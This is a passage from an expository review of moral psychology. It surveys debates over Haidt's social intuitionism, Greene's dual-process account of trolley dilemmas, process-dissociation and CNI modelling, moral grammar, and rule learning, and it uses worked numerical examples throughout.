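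But Beth likes Robert too, so she can't settle the matter just by agreeing with a friend. Haidt expects people to think harder in situations like this, and to use the two rare links. Beth might learn that Robert's father had gone into hospital that morning. She would be using the reasoned judgment link if she applied the principle that an emergency excuses a broken promise and concluded that Robert did nothing wrong. Or she might use the private reflection link, by picturing herself in the hospital corridor and feeling sympathy for him. She would then have two competing intuitions, and could follow the stronger or use a rule to choose between them. Haidt suspects that people in this position usually think about the problem until one side feels right, and then stop.

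When Beth reports back to Anna, the process starts again in Anna's mind. If either of them began without a strong feeling, they will probably move closer together. If both feel strongly, each may think of more arguments for her own side, and they may end up further apart.

Four of the model's six links involve reasoning, and in three of them reasoning can change a judgment. Haidt's distinctive claim is that people seldom change their own judgments by reasoning alone, and that reasoning affects judgments mostly through other people.

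### Haidt's four reasons for doubt

People's reasons and judgments usually match, but this does not show which came first. In a study by Elliot Turiel and others, people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and the researchers attributed the judgment to the belief. Haidt points out that opposition to abortion might equally have led people to the belief. He gives four reasons for thinking that the judgment usually comes first.

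People evaluate things very quickly. They respond to pleasant and unpleasant words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second, and they form almost the same impression of someone from five seconds of behaviour as from much longer observation. Haidt infers that they probably judge conduct in the same way. He thinks Kohlberg's interviews hid this, because a stranger who challenges every answer ("what if Heinz didn't love his wife?") makes people reason more than they normally would.

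Haidt's next reason is that people's motives bias their reasoning. Participants who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their stated attitudes towards the partner's before the conversation began. Students with strong views on the death penalty readily accepted research that supported them and looked for faults in research that did not. Haidt compares people to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge. He allows that they may reason objectively when they have time, want to be accurate, and have no prior judgment, relationship or cherished belief to protect. But he thinks these conditions are more common in interviews about imaginary dilemmas than in gossip and quarrels.

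He also argues that people invent explanations without realising it. In one experiment, participants took electric shocks, some after swallowing a placebo that supposedly caused the same symptoms as a shock. Those who took the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their palpitations. Yet only 25% of them said they had made that connection. One suggested he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgments in a similar way, by choosing from the reasons their culture accepts. Young children, for example, may say an act is wrong because the culprit will be punished, but they also say hitting is wrong even when nobody punishes it.

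His last reason concerns behaviour. People who do well on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but this may be because they are more intelligent and have more self-control. Psychopaths can be intelligent and understand that they are hurting others, and still not care. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area behind the bridge of the nose, still know moral rules but lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions.

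These arguments vary in strength. The evidence on speed shows that a fast process exists, but not that it produces most moral judgments. The evidence on invented explanations comes mostly from outside morality. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, the psychologist Cordelia Fine (2006) replies that people who did reach a moral judgment by conscious reasoning would presumably be right about their reasons, even if they wrongly explain their reactions to electric shocks. The argument from behaviour shows that feeling helps people act well, but it doesn't show how they judge. Haidt himself says that the brain-damaged patients could still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally.

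The evidence about bias is more damaging to rationalists, because some of it concerns real moral commitments. But it shows that people defend judgments they already hold, not how they first formed them. Haidt presented his model as "a plausible alternative" and not as an established fact, because so much of his evidence came from other fields. He also meant it only as a description. He did not claim that people ought to follow their intuitions, and he cited evidence that doing so often has bad results in public policy.

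### Reasoning that comes before the intuition

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), Pizarro and Bloom agree with Haidt that psychologists had paid too much attention to reasoning, and that natural selection produced emotions such as anger at cheats. But Haidt looks for reasoning between an event and the judgment of it, and they think much of it happens earlier and shapes the intuition that the event later triggers.

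People can shape an intuition by changing how they interpret a situation. A teacher's anger at a student who missed an exam can quickly turn to sympathy when she learns of a death in the student's family. In an experiment that Pizarro and Bloom cite, people watched films of factory accidents, and those told to take a detached, analytical attitude showed less distress, as measured by the skin's electrical response. This supports the claim that people can alter their emotional reactions by thinking differently. It is weaker evidence about moral judgment, which the experimenters did not measure.

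People can also choose what to expose themselves to. Students who took a course on racism with an African American professor showed less negative bias in their automatic responses to African Americans. People can also anticipate their later feelings and plan around them in ways that work against sympathy. When people knew they would have to decide whether to help the person in a film, they preferred an objective version to a more emotional one. After the Second World War, according to Pizarro and Bloom, Belgians wanted to try collaborators quickly because they had learned from the previous war that punishments grew milder as passions cooled.

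Pizarro and Bloom add that many real moral problems don't prompt an immediate intuition, such as how much to give to charity or whether to permit research on stem cells. Someone who has once thought carefully about stem cells may respond to the subject automatically from then on. Such reasoning may have lasting effects even if it takes up little of a person's time, just as, they note, a 30-second assault can change someone's emotional life.

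Haidt replied in *The emotional dog does learn new tricks* (2003). He had never denied that people can train their intuitions, and had recommended it in his 2001 paper. He praised schools that Kohlberg set up in the 1970s, where students made and enforced their own rules and had the same vote as their teachers, and he thought that years of this could improve their intuitions about fairness. Pizarro and Bloom acknowledge that his model leaves room for the processes they describe. Replying to other critics in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt again denied that he had left out reasoning, but accepted that its scope and nature could legitimately be disputed.

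The two sides still disagree about how much reasoning shapes intuitions. Haidt expects practice and the company of peers to do most of the training, while Pizarro and Bloom give more weight to deliberate thought. Nobody in this exchange had measured how many intuitions would be different if people had never reasoned about the subject.

### Intuitions as habits

The philosopher Hanno Sauer takes the idea of trained intuitions further in *Educated Intuitions* (2014). He concedes that reasoning has almost no visible influence on a single judgment at a single moment, but he compares moral intuitions to habits. A man who cycles home from work may unlock his bicycle and follow the route without thinking, but he acquired the routine because he wanted to get home, and he still follows it for that reason. Sauer argues that moral reasoning can likewise become automatic with repetition, and that if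 it was rational when it was slow and deliberate, it remains rational when it becomes quick.

If Sauer is right, the reasons people give after a judgment may accurately describe the considerations that formed the intuition. But people may also be confabulating, which means sincerely giving reasons that had nothing to do with it. Sauer discusses a man who comes to oppose torture because he has fallen in love with a woman who opposes it, and who then says that torture violates human dignity. Dignity did not cause his change of mind, but Sauer thinks that whether he is confabulating depends on whether he would reconsider his view if someone undermined the argument from dignity. If he would, his view does depend on that argument, and he is not confabulating.

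This test is useful because researchers could apply it without knowing where the intuition came from. The claim about habits is harder to check, since people can acquire an intuition through upbringing without any reasons. Sauer's book opens with the example of eleventh-century Venetians, who were outraged when a Greek princess ate with a fork. Table manners later changed completely, but according to the sociologist Norbert Elias, people's feelings changed first and they justified the change by hygiene only afterwards. Modern diners therefore make quick judgments about manners and have good reasons for them, but the reasons did not produce the judgments. A rationalist has to show that reasons generally do help produce moral intuitions.

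### Overriding a reaction on the spot

Fine argues that people can also intervene before an intuition becomes a judgment. In one of the experiments she reviews, researchers planted positive or negative personality traits in participants' minds and then asked them to form an impression of someone in a supposedly unrelated task. Participants tended to see the planted traits in the person. They avoided this only if they were trying to be accurate and were not also rehearsing digits. Rehearsing digits uses up attention, so the participants who resisted the influence seem to have done so by a controlled process.

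In an experiment closer to moral judgment, participants who had watched a film of a brutal beating were angry and judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly than people who had watched a neutral film. Angry participants who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher overcame this effect. This suggests that people can correct for anger, but it is compatible with Haidt's model, in which people turn to reasoning when the social situation requires a thorough look at a case.

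Fine thinks that control can become automatic. In a study of people low in prejudice, some admitted that their reactions to stereotyped groups fell short of their own standards. They rated racist jokes more favourably when distracted. Others reported no such gap and disliked the jokes just as much when distracted. Fine suggests that this second group may have practised until control no longer took any effort. But the study did not follow anyone over time, so some of the second group may never have had a prejudiced reaction to overcome.

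Most of this evidence, like Haidt's evidence on speed, is about impressions of people rather than judgments of their actions, so both sides are extrapolating. The standards people use to correct themselves may also be intuitions. If a man suppresses a stereotype because prejudice strikes him as wrong, he is using one intuition to control another, and a rationalist would still need to show that he reached the controlling one by reasoning.

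Sauer lists Fine and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett among those who insist on the role of conscious deliberation. Kennett and Fine have defended a stronger claim, that only someone with the capacity to shape and endorse her reactions by reflection can make real moral judgments, though she need not use it every time. Their claim is partly about what to call a moral judgment, and Haidt uses the term more loosely. He could accept their psychology and still say that people seldom use the capacity.

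### Comparing one case with another

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Joshua May describe three forms of reasoning that they think can change moral attitudes: applying a general principle, taking account of what others think, and comparing one's judgments of similar cases. Kumar developed the last idea, consistency reasoning, with Richmond Campbell.

Suppose Beth reminds Anna that Anna herself cancelled a weekend trip last spring, when her sister was ill, and saw nothing wrong with it. Anna has judged two similar acts differently. She can look for a morally relevant difference, for instance that nobody lost any money last spring. If she finds one, she can keep both judgments, but she must then treat the difference as relevant elsewhere and excuse other people who cancel without costing anyone money. If she finds none, she has a reason to give up one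 of the judgments. Consistency alone does not determine which, so she may forgive Robert or decide that she behaved badly herself.

Haidt describes comparisons of this kind, such as the argument that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler and therefore had to be stopped, as reasoning designed to trigger intuitions in the listener. Beth's reminder might likewise work only by making Anna feel guilty. If comparisons persuade only by arousing feelings, a vivid but misleading one should do about as well as a fair one. If people instead reason about consistency, a comparison should lose its effect once someone points out a relevant difference.

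### Fast, emotional and insensitive to reasons

Being fast, being emotional and being insensitive to reasons are separate properties of a moral judgment, and researchers need different evidence for each. People debating social intuitionism often assume that these properties go together.

Response times can show that a person made a judgment too quickly to have gone through conscious steps, but they don't reveal what information the person used. May and Kumar give the example of someone who decided ten days ago to avoid a Mr Williams and jumps behind a wall on seeing him in the lobby. The reaction takes an instant, but it depends on an inference from the earlier decision. In *Reasoning beyond Consequences*, May argues that moral judgment also involves unconscious inference. People take account of whether a harm was intentional or accidental, whether it came from an act or an omission, and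 whether it was a means to an end or a by-product, and he thinks they can do so without conscious deliberation.

Part of the disagreement between May and Haidt is over the word "reasoning". May applies it to unconscious inference, while Haidt reserves it for processes with at least some conscious steps. Haidt can therefore agree that intuitions take account of intentions and still deny that moral reasoning, in his sense, produced the judgment. But May's point affects what follows from social intuitionism, because people's judgments may still respond to good reasons even if they seldom reason consciously before they judge.

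A judgment is emotional if a feeling causes it or is part of it. Researchers can test this by measuring or manipulating people's feelings. An emotional judgment can still respond to reasons, as the teacher's anger at her absent student did when it changed with the facts. The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, notes that Aristotle and Hume both thought that emotions alert people to reasons but can also mislead them. Hume compared correcting moral feelings to correcting the senses. People learn to allow for the way a straight stick looks bent in water, and they can learn to allow for partiality towards their friends in the same way. A judgment can also be fast without being emotional. A spectator who cares nothing about a match may still see at once that a player has cheated.

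A judgment is insensitive to reasons if it would stay the same however the relevant facts changed. We can test this by changing a fact and asking again. Slow judgments can be insensitive too, as when someone spends an evening collecting arguments for a view he would never give up. Sensitivity is a matter of degree. Anna might soften when she hears about Robert's father but not when she hears that the deposit was small. Haidt's best-known evidence for insensitivity is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgment while unable to give a reason for it. But these people may be responding to a reason that they cannot put into words.

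A moral judgment can respond to facts and still be unjustified. Someone prejudiced against foreigners will judge the same act differently depending on the nationality of the person who did it, though nationality is not a good reason to do so. Experiments can show which facts change people's judgments, but rationalists who claim that people respond to good reasons must also answer the moral question of whether those facts should count.

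### What would tell the two views apart

Haidt proposed interfering with people's reasoning while they make moral judgments, for example by giving them a second task. He predicted that their justifications would get worse but their judgments would not, whereas rationalists should expect both to get worse. This is a fair test of Kohlberg's view that people reason their way to a judgment. But the result Haidt predicted can't count against Sauer or Pizarro and Bloom, who would also expect the judgment to survive if the reasoning took place years earlier.

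He also proposed making interviews more like ordinary life by using real events, people the participant knows and an audience. He expected the reasoning to become recognisably post hoc under these conditions in three ways. People would try to change the facts of the story or raise side issues, their judgments would barely change even when the facts changed a lot, and they would take longer after the verdict to give a first substantial reason. The delay is weak evidence, because someone may need time to recall the reasons behind a habit. Judgments that barely change with the facts would be much harder for a rationalist to explain.

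A recent result, however, suggests that reflection can change a moral judgment and not just defend it. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. Haidt could reply that he would expect reasoning to have the most influence on dilemmas in a study, though the same result in a quarrel between friends would be a more serious problem for his view.

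To test whether earlier reasoning shapes later intuitions, researchers would need to follow people over time. They could choose a new issue that few people have a view on, and randomly assign some participants to work through the arguments in private and others to learn only what their friends think. Some months later they could test everyone's quick reactions. Haidt's account implies that friends' opinions should affect those reactions more than private reasoning does. If Sauer and Pizarro and Bloom are right, the quick reactions of those who worked through the arguments should match the conclusions they reached, and should change in new cases where the arguments no longer apply.

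The researchers could then refute the reasons that participants gave. Revised judgments would support the rationalists, while participants keeping their judgments and switching to another reason would support Haidt. Neither result would show how often people reason about moral questions in daily life. Diaries might help, but they would be unreliable on this point if Haidt is right that people misreport the causes of their judgments.

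## The dual-process account of moral judgment

Haidt and his opponents disagree about how often people reason their way to a moral judgment. Greene's dual-process account adds a claim about which judgments people reach by reasoning. In this account, automatic emotional responses favour deontological judgments, while controlled reasoning favours consequentialist ones. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene presents the account as a synthesis of Haidt's emphasis on emotion and Kohlberg's on deliberate thought.

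### From the dilemma to the verdict

In Greene's model, the automatic response is a reaction to the act itself. The thought of pushing a man off a bridge sets off a quick negative feeling, which Greene links to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional reactions. The feeling is strongest when the harm is "personal", which he now roughly defines as harm that someone inflicts actively, intentionally and with the force of their own muscles. People can react to these features without realizing it.

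Controlled reasoning deals with outcomes. In both trolley stories it compares one death with five, and how the one person dies makes no difference.

There are two explanations of how people settle a conflict between feeling and reasoning. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* describes one in which reasoning decides when there is no strong feeling. If a strong feeling conflicts with the reasoning, one brain region detects the conflict and another can respond by exerting control. The person gives the reasoned answer if control succeeds; otherwise, the feeling determines the judgment.

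In Greene's later version, the amygdala produces an emotional objection to the harmful act, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs it against the lives saved. But patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approve of more sacrifices, whereas damage to a neutral weighing mechanism should not favour either side. Greene suggests that the emotional objection can influence behaviour only through this region, while reasoning has another route. That would explain the patients' judgments, but he already knew about them when he proposed it, so the idea needs a separate test. The two versions also differ on how much control people exercise. Someone who approves of the push has overridden a feeling in the first version, but in the second the feeling may have been too weak to change the judgment.

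Flipping the switch in Switch arouses little feeling, so most people compare one death with five and approve. In Footbridge, the push arouses a strong feeling, and most people judge by it. Greene (2010), in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, gives approval rates of about 90% for Switch and, in one of his own experiments, 30% for the push. Approval rose to about 60% when the man could instead drop the victim through a trapdoor. The victim's body still stops the trolley, so the 30-point difference reflects the use of personal force. Approval for the trapdoor is still well below that for Switch, probably because the man is still using the victim as a means.

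### Automatic settings and manual mode

Greene compares the mind to a camera. Automatic settings such as "portrait" and "landscape" are quick and work well in situations the manufacturer foresaw. Manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but the photographer can use it for anything. Moral intuitions are like the automatic settings, and controlled reasoning is like manual mode. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer can turn the automatic settings off, whereas people's intuitions keep working while they reason.

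Greene says that people acquire automatic settings in three ways. An animal may inherit a fear of its predators. People can also learn a reaction from their culture, so that those who have never met a Nazi still recoil from a swastika. And individuals learn from their own experience, as a child does after touching a hot stove. All three depend on somebody's past experience, so he thinks intuitions are likely to fail on new problems. These include global warming, the use of modern technology to bomb or help strangers on the other side of the world, and living alongside people whose moral intuitions differ from one's own.

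Greene illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would call someone a monster for letting a child drown in a pond to avoid ruining a $2,000 suit. They are much more lenient towards someone who buys the suit when the same money could save a child's life abroad. Greene suggests that we feel an emotional pull to help a child in front of us but not one on another continent, and that we had no evolutionary reason to feel it for distant children. He accepts Haidt's view that careful reasoning has made up perhaps 1% of moral thinking so far, but expects that we will need more of it in future.

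Greene later stated the idea as a principle, quoted in the lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*. He argues that genes, culture and experience are the only known sources of the information that automatic processes need. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about unfamiliar problems, those with which they have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. He concludes that people should rely less on intuition and more on reasoning for such problems.

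This is sensible advice, but it is hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar. *Cognitive Miracles* gives the example of cartoons, which people can follow easily the first time they see one, because the principles they use to follow moving objects also apply to drawings. A moral intuition might carry over to new cases in the same way. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, also criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity.

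Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign of faulty intuition. If two people know the facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of them has a faulty intuition. Unless they can tell whose it is, he says, both should distrust their intuitions. But by that test, a slave whose owner disagreed with her might have to doubt her intuition that slavery is wrong. Disagreement can come from conflicting interests as well as from a lack of experience.

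### Habits and plans

In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed a revision of the dual-process account. According to Greene, both trace the conflict to two general ways of learning what to do, which people also use outside morality. In model-free learning, a person values a type of action by how such actions have turned out before. In model-based learning, a person uses knowledge of causes to predict what an action will lead to this time, and values that outcome.

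Suppose a girl gets into trouble whenever she pushes another child, a result worth −10 to her. Pushing starts with a stored value of 0, and each experience moves that value halfway towards the latest result. Her first three pushes lower it to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Standing still has never brought her anything good or bad, so its value is 0.

One day a bicycle is about to hit her brother, and she can push him out of the way. She predicts that the push will graze his knee, which she values at −2, and that a collision would break his leg, which she values at −20. Planning therefore favours pushing him. The habit-like values favour standing still, because they are 0 for standing still and −8.75 for pushing, and neither number reflects the presence of the bicycle.

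Footbridge has the same structure. Most people have learned that pushing others brings pain and disapproval, and the stored value remains even when the story stipulates that the push will save five lives. Flipping a switch has no such history, so in Switch only the plan matters. This revision explains where the aversion comes from and avoids a simple contrast between feeling and thought, since both systems assign values.

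Cushman and Crockett need to explain how people decide which of the actions they see count as the same type. Hardly anyone has experience with trapdoors, yet about 40% of Greene's participants rejected using one. If their rejection came from a stored value, that value must have been attached to something more abstract than a bodily movement, such as using a person to stop a trolley.

### Quick consequentialist answers

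The second revision concerns timing. If people need controlled reasoning to reach a consequentialist judgment, those who approve of the push should first oppose it and then correct themselves. Bago and De Neys tested this in 2019 by having participants answer the same question twice, first under time pressure while doing another task, and then without either constraint. According to the lecture notes *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, some participants corrected themselves, but in the vast majority of cases where the final answer was consequentialist, the first had been too.

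Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, asked whether people who give deontological answers think of the consequences only if they deliberate, and reported evidence that such people grasp the consequences intuitively. On this view, both the moral rule and the consequences come to mind early, and people who refuse to push have usually noticed that five people will die.

These results are evidence against a strict sequence in which people feel first and count second. They are weaker evidence that no reasoning was involved, because seeing that five is more than one takes little time or attention. Some participants may also have thought about similar problems years earlier, in which case Sauer would call their quick answers the product of past reasoning.

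In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) still maintains, mainly on the basis of brain damage studies, that sacrificial dilemmas set an emotional response against a rational one, but he accepts that the conflict is not between a fast process and a slow one. This is a substantial change, but he can give up the claim about speed and keep the one about emotion because the two are separate, as the philosopher Kahane argued in *On the Wrong Track* (2012). However, if counting lives can itself be quick and intuitive, it is less clear that consequentialist judgments belong to manual mode.

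### What a forced choice leaves out

In Footbridge, pushing the man saves five people but breaks the rule against killing. Someone may approve of the push because she cares a great deal about the five, or only because killing does not trouble her much. An experimenter cannot tell which from a yes-or-no answer.

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski used a method called process dissociation. They compared dilemmas in which harming someone maximises welfare with dilemmas in which it does not. In one example of the second kind, a man might push someone off a bridge to stop a trolley from denting an empty wagon. Pushing the victim would then both break the rule against harm and lead to a worse outcome.

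The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she does not, she follows the rule against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise she accepts the harm. If the harm does not maximise welfare, she rejects it whether she judges by outcomes or by the rule, so her rejection rate is *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. If the harm maximises welfare, she rejects it only when she follows the rule, so the rate is (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second rate by (1 − *U*) gives *D*.

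For example, Clara rejects harm in 90% of the dilemmas where it does not maximise welfare and in 60% of those where it does. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The table compares her with two other imaginary participants.

| Participant | Rejection rate when harm does not maximise welfare | Rejection rate when it does | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
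| David | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Emil | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

David and Emil both accept 60% of the sacrifices that would maximise welfare, so they would score as equally consequentialist on an ordinary test. But David differs from Clara only in caring less about the rule; he responds to outcomes no more than she does. Emil gives outcomes more weight than Clara does and cares about the rule almost as much.

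In process dissociation, rejecting the harm always means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening in anything will get a high *D* even if she has no particular objection to killing. In 2017, Gawronski and colleagues addressed this weakness with the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

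To measure all three, researchers need some dilemmas in which a norm requires action and others in which a norm forbids it. For instance, a lifeguard has a duty to rescue a drowning swimmer. In one version the rescue endangers nobody else, and in another the wake of her boat would drown two other people. Combining the two kinds of norm with the two kinds of outcome gives four types of dilemma.

Suppose that when a norm forbids the action, a participant acts in 30% of the dilemmas where the benefits exceed the costs and in 10% of those where they do not. When a norm requires the action, her rates are 70% and 50%. Under either norm, better consequences raise the rate by 20 points, so *C* is 0.2. With the same consequences, the rate is 40 points higher when a norm requires the action than when one forbids it. Norms can determine only the 80% of judgments that consequences do not, so *N* is 0.4/0.8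 = 0.5. Neither consequences nor norms determine the remaining 40% of judgments. These consist of the 10% in which she acts, which is her lowest rate, and the 30% in which she does not, so *I* is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Real answers do not fit this neatly, so researchers look for the three values that best match all four rates.

The extra quantity changes how some earlier results can be interpreted. Greene expects people to become more deontological when they have less chance to deliberate, but *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* reports that Gawronski and colleagues found only a stronger preference for inaction. The study of reflection that Kara-Yakoubian reports also does not fit Greene's account well. Reflection made people more sensitive to norms, but not to consequences, and it did not change their preference for inaction. If controlled reasoning mainly compares costs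 and benefits, reflection should have made people more sensitive to consequences too.

### Counting lives and impartial concern

Someone who consistently responds to outcomes may still not think as a utilitarian does. According to Kahane, a utilitarian would approve of the push by reasoning that we must impartially maximise well-being, that five lives are worth more than one, and that we must therefore sacrifice the one. He doubts that ordinary participants reason like this. A strict utilitarian would say that pushing is required, but when researchers let participants distinguish between permitted and required acts, those who approve of pushing nearly always say it is only permitted.

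Kahane adds that reducing serious harm is a more modest aim than maximising happiness. He predicts that far fewer people would approve of killing one person if it made many others happier instead of saving their lives, and that hardly anyone would say we should push one person to save two. His simpler explanation is that people see a reason to save lives, notice that five is more than one, and conclude that the sacrifice is allowed. A person could think this while rejecting utilitarianism.

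Kahane also denies that controlled reasoning has a special link with consequentialist judgments. He argues that it lets people weigh competing considerations and sometimes reach a conclusion, consequentialist or not, that goes against their first intuition. Someone might decide after much thought that she must not lie to a friend even though the truth will hurt him, which would be a deontological judgment reached by controlled reasoning. Kahane adds that nearly all the evidence for the link comes from dilemmas like Footbridge, although Greene intends his account to cover moral judgment in general.

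In 2015 Kahane and colleagues extended the criticism, reporting that people who approve of more sacrifices in these dilemmas do not show more impartial concern in other ways, such as willingness to help distant strangers. For example, someone may be ready to push the man off the bridge and still see nothing wrong with buying the $2,000 suit.

Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 that a forced choice doesn't distinguish people like David from people like Emil. Using process dissociation, they argued that people with antisocial traits accept sacrifices because of a low *D* rather than a high *U*, and that a high *U* is associated with moral concern. They also found that professional philosophers who favour consequentialism are more likely to approve of the sacrifices.

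This is a good answer to the charge that people approve of the push only because they are callous. It is less convincing about impartiality, because *U* measures only how much the outcomes in a set of stories affect someone's answers. Emil could have a high *U* and still give nothing to children abroad. Greene can also reply that he defines "consequentialist" by the verdict, not the motive. But on that definition, an experiment on who approves of the push cannot show how people think when they are trying to do the most good for everyone.

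## Moral judgment as unconscious rules or imagined agreement

A quick reaction can come from an unconscious calculation, although Greene's account contrasts the two. People understand most sentences as soon as they hear them, for example, even though they must work out who did what to whom. Some researchers think moral intuitions likewise come from unconscious rules, which may be inborn or learned. Others think that people judge an act by asking whether everyone affected would agree to it, and that they can do this without actually discussing it.

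### The comparison with language

English speakers know that "Is the man who is tall happy?" is grammatical and that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is not, though few could state the rule and few parents teach it. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with part of the grammar they need. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral judgment might work similarly. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, the psychologist Marc Hauser's group credits Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail with defending the idea since then.

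In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) gives two arguments that people make moral judgments using unconscious, partly inborn rules. First, people can judge cases they have never met, so they must have rules for reaching verdicts, not just memories of past ones. Second, he argues that children come to know more about right and wrong than their experience could have taught them, so part of this knowledge must be inborn. A parent who says "don't hit your sister" does not explain the difference between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect, yet most adults judge as if they knew it.

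The moral grammar hypothesis allows morality to vary between cultures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders think people inherit the capacity for morality and some limits on its content, and each culture selects a local morality within those limits, much as children learn the language spoken around them. Mikhail claimed only "modest support" for the hypothesis from the evidence he reviewed.

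### Switch and Footbridge, step by step

The trolley stories do not mention means, side effects or battery, so listeners have to supply these ideas themselves. Mikhail proposes that they do so unconsciously and then apply two rules. One forbids intentional battery, which is harmful contact without the person's consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits an otherwise forbidden act if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only its good effects, these outweigh the bad ones, and no better alternative is available.

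| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The man flips the switch, the trolley turns away from the five, and then it hits the one | The man pushes the victim, the trolley hits the victim, and then it slows down before reaching the five |
| Causes | Turning the trolley saves the five and also kills the one | The collision with the victim saves the five |
| Good and bad effects | Five people live and one dies | Five people live and one dies |
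| Aims | Saving the five is the goal, and the death is a side effect | Saving the five is the goal, and the collision is the means |
| Battery | The man foresees it but does not intend it | The man intends it |
| Double effect | Permits the act | Does not permit the act |

The order of events matters because a cause must come before its effect. In Switch, the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns, before it reaches the man on the side track, so his death can't have saved them. The listener also has to assume what the person who turns the trolley is aiming for, because the story doesn't say. Mikhail proposes that people presume a good purpose unless they have evidence of a bad one.

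This derivation explains only part of the difference between the two cases. Greene's trapdoor version suggests that people also object to the personal force of the push, which double effect does not cover. Mikhail could count the push as another battery, but he would then need to say how much each battery adds, which neither rule specifies.

A better test keeps personal force out of the comparison. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) used a side track that loops back to the main one, so that diverting the trolley helps only if something on the loop stops it. In one version a heavy man stops it, and in the other a heavy object does, with a man standing in front of the object. About 56% of participants accepted flipping the switch when the man's body was the means, and about 72% when his death was a side effect. People seem to respond to the distinction, but 16 points is a small difference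 for a basic rule of moral grammar.

### Rules that people cannot state

If people apply these rules unconsciously, they should often be unable to state them. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked people to explain why they had judged pairs of similar cases differently. About four in five could explain their judgments when the cases differed in whether someone caused harm by acting or by failing to act. Only about a third could do so when the cases differed in whether the harm was a means to an end or a side effect, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect.

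In 2010 Harvard found Hauser responsible for scientific misconduct. The publicly known cases involved his monkey experiments, not these surveys, and other teams have repeatedly found that people accept Switch more readily than Footbridge.

People's failure to state a principle is also weak evidence that they have been applying it. Two-thirds of the participants might have been following the principle of double effect unconsciously, but something else, such as a learned dislike of using people, could have led them to the same answers in these cases.

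Another difficulty is that, in Mikhail's account, people work out what someone intended before they judge whether the act was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said the chairman had done so intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not. His attitude was the same in both versions, so people seem to have decided what he intended partly by how bad the result was. If they judge trolley cases the same way, they might call the death in Footbridge intended because the push already seems wrong to them.

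### Learning a rule's scope from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees that people judge by rules, but in *Rational Rules* (2021) he argues that children can learn them by sound statistical reasoning. He is responding to the argument that children have too little evidence to learn what they know from experience. Nobody tells a child that a rule against breaking toys does not also require her to stop others from breaking them, but Nichols thinks she can infer this from the examples she hears.

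Suppose the child is choosing between a narrow rule against doing a certain kind of harm and a wide rule against doing it or letting it happen. Say there are 100 ways to break the wide rule, 40 of which also break the narrow one, and she hears about violations at random. If the narrow rule is the real one, each of the 40 has a 1 in 40 chance of being the next example. If the wide rule is the real one, the chance is 1 in 100. Each example of someone doing the harm therefore favours the narrow rule by a factor of 2.5. After four such examples and no others, the factor is 2.5⁴, or about 39. The absence of examples about letting harm happen is evidence for the narrow rule, because under the wide rule she would probably have heard one by now.

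Nichols and his colleagues tested this by giving adults examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules. When every example showed someone doing the forbidden thing, the adults inferred a rule against doing it but not against allowing it. This shows that people can learn rules this way, though adults already know many rules and may have guessed that the new ones would be similar.

The proposal weakens the case for inborn rules, but nativists can still defend part of it. The child can choose between the two rules only if she can already tell doing from allowing. To learn double effect, she must also be able to represent an event as a means or as a side effect, and she must hear examples that separate the two. She may not hear many, since parents seldom discuss harm that somebody foresaw but did not intend. Nichols's account is therefore more convincing for acts and omissions than for means and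 side effects, the distinction Mikhail needs most.

### "What if everybody did that?"

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied how people make moral judgments when no rule exists yet. They propose that people sometimes ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way, a method they call universalization. Becoming a dentist passes this test because, although society would collapse if everyone became one, everyone is already free to do so and few people want to.

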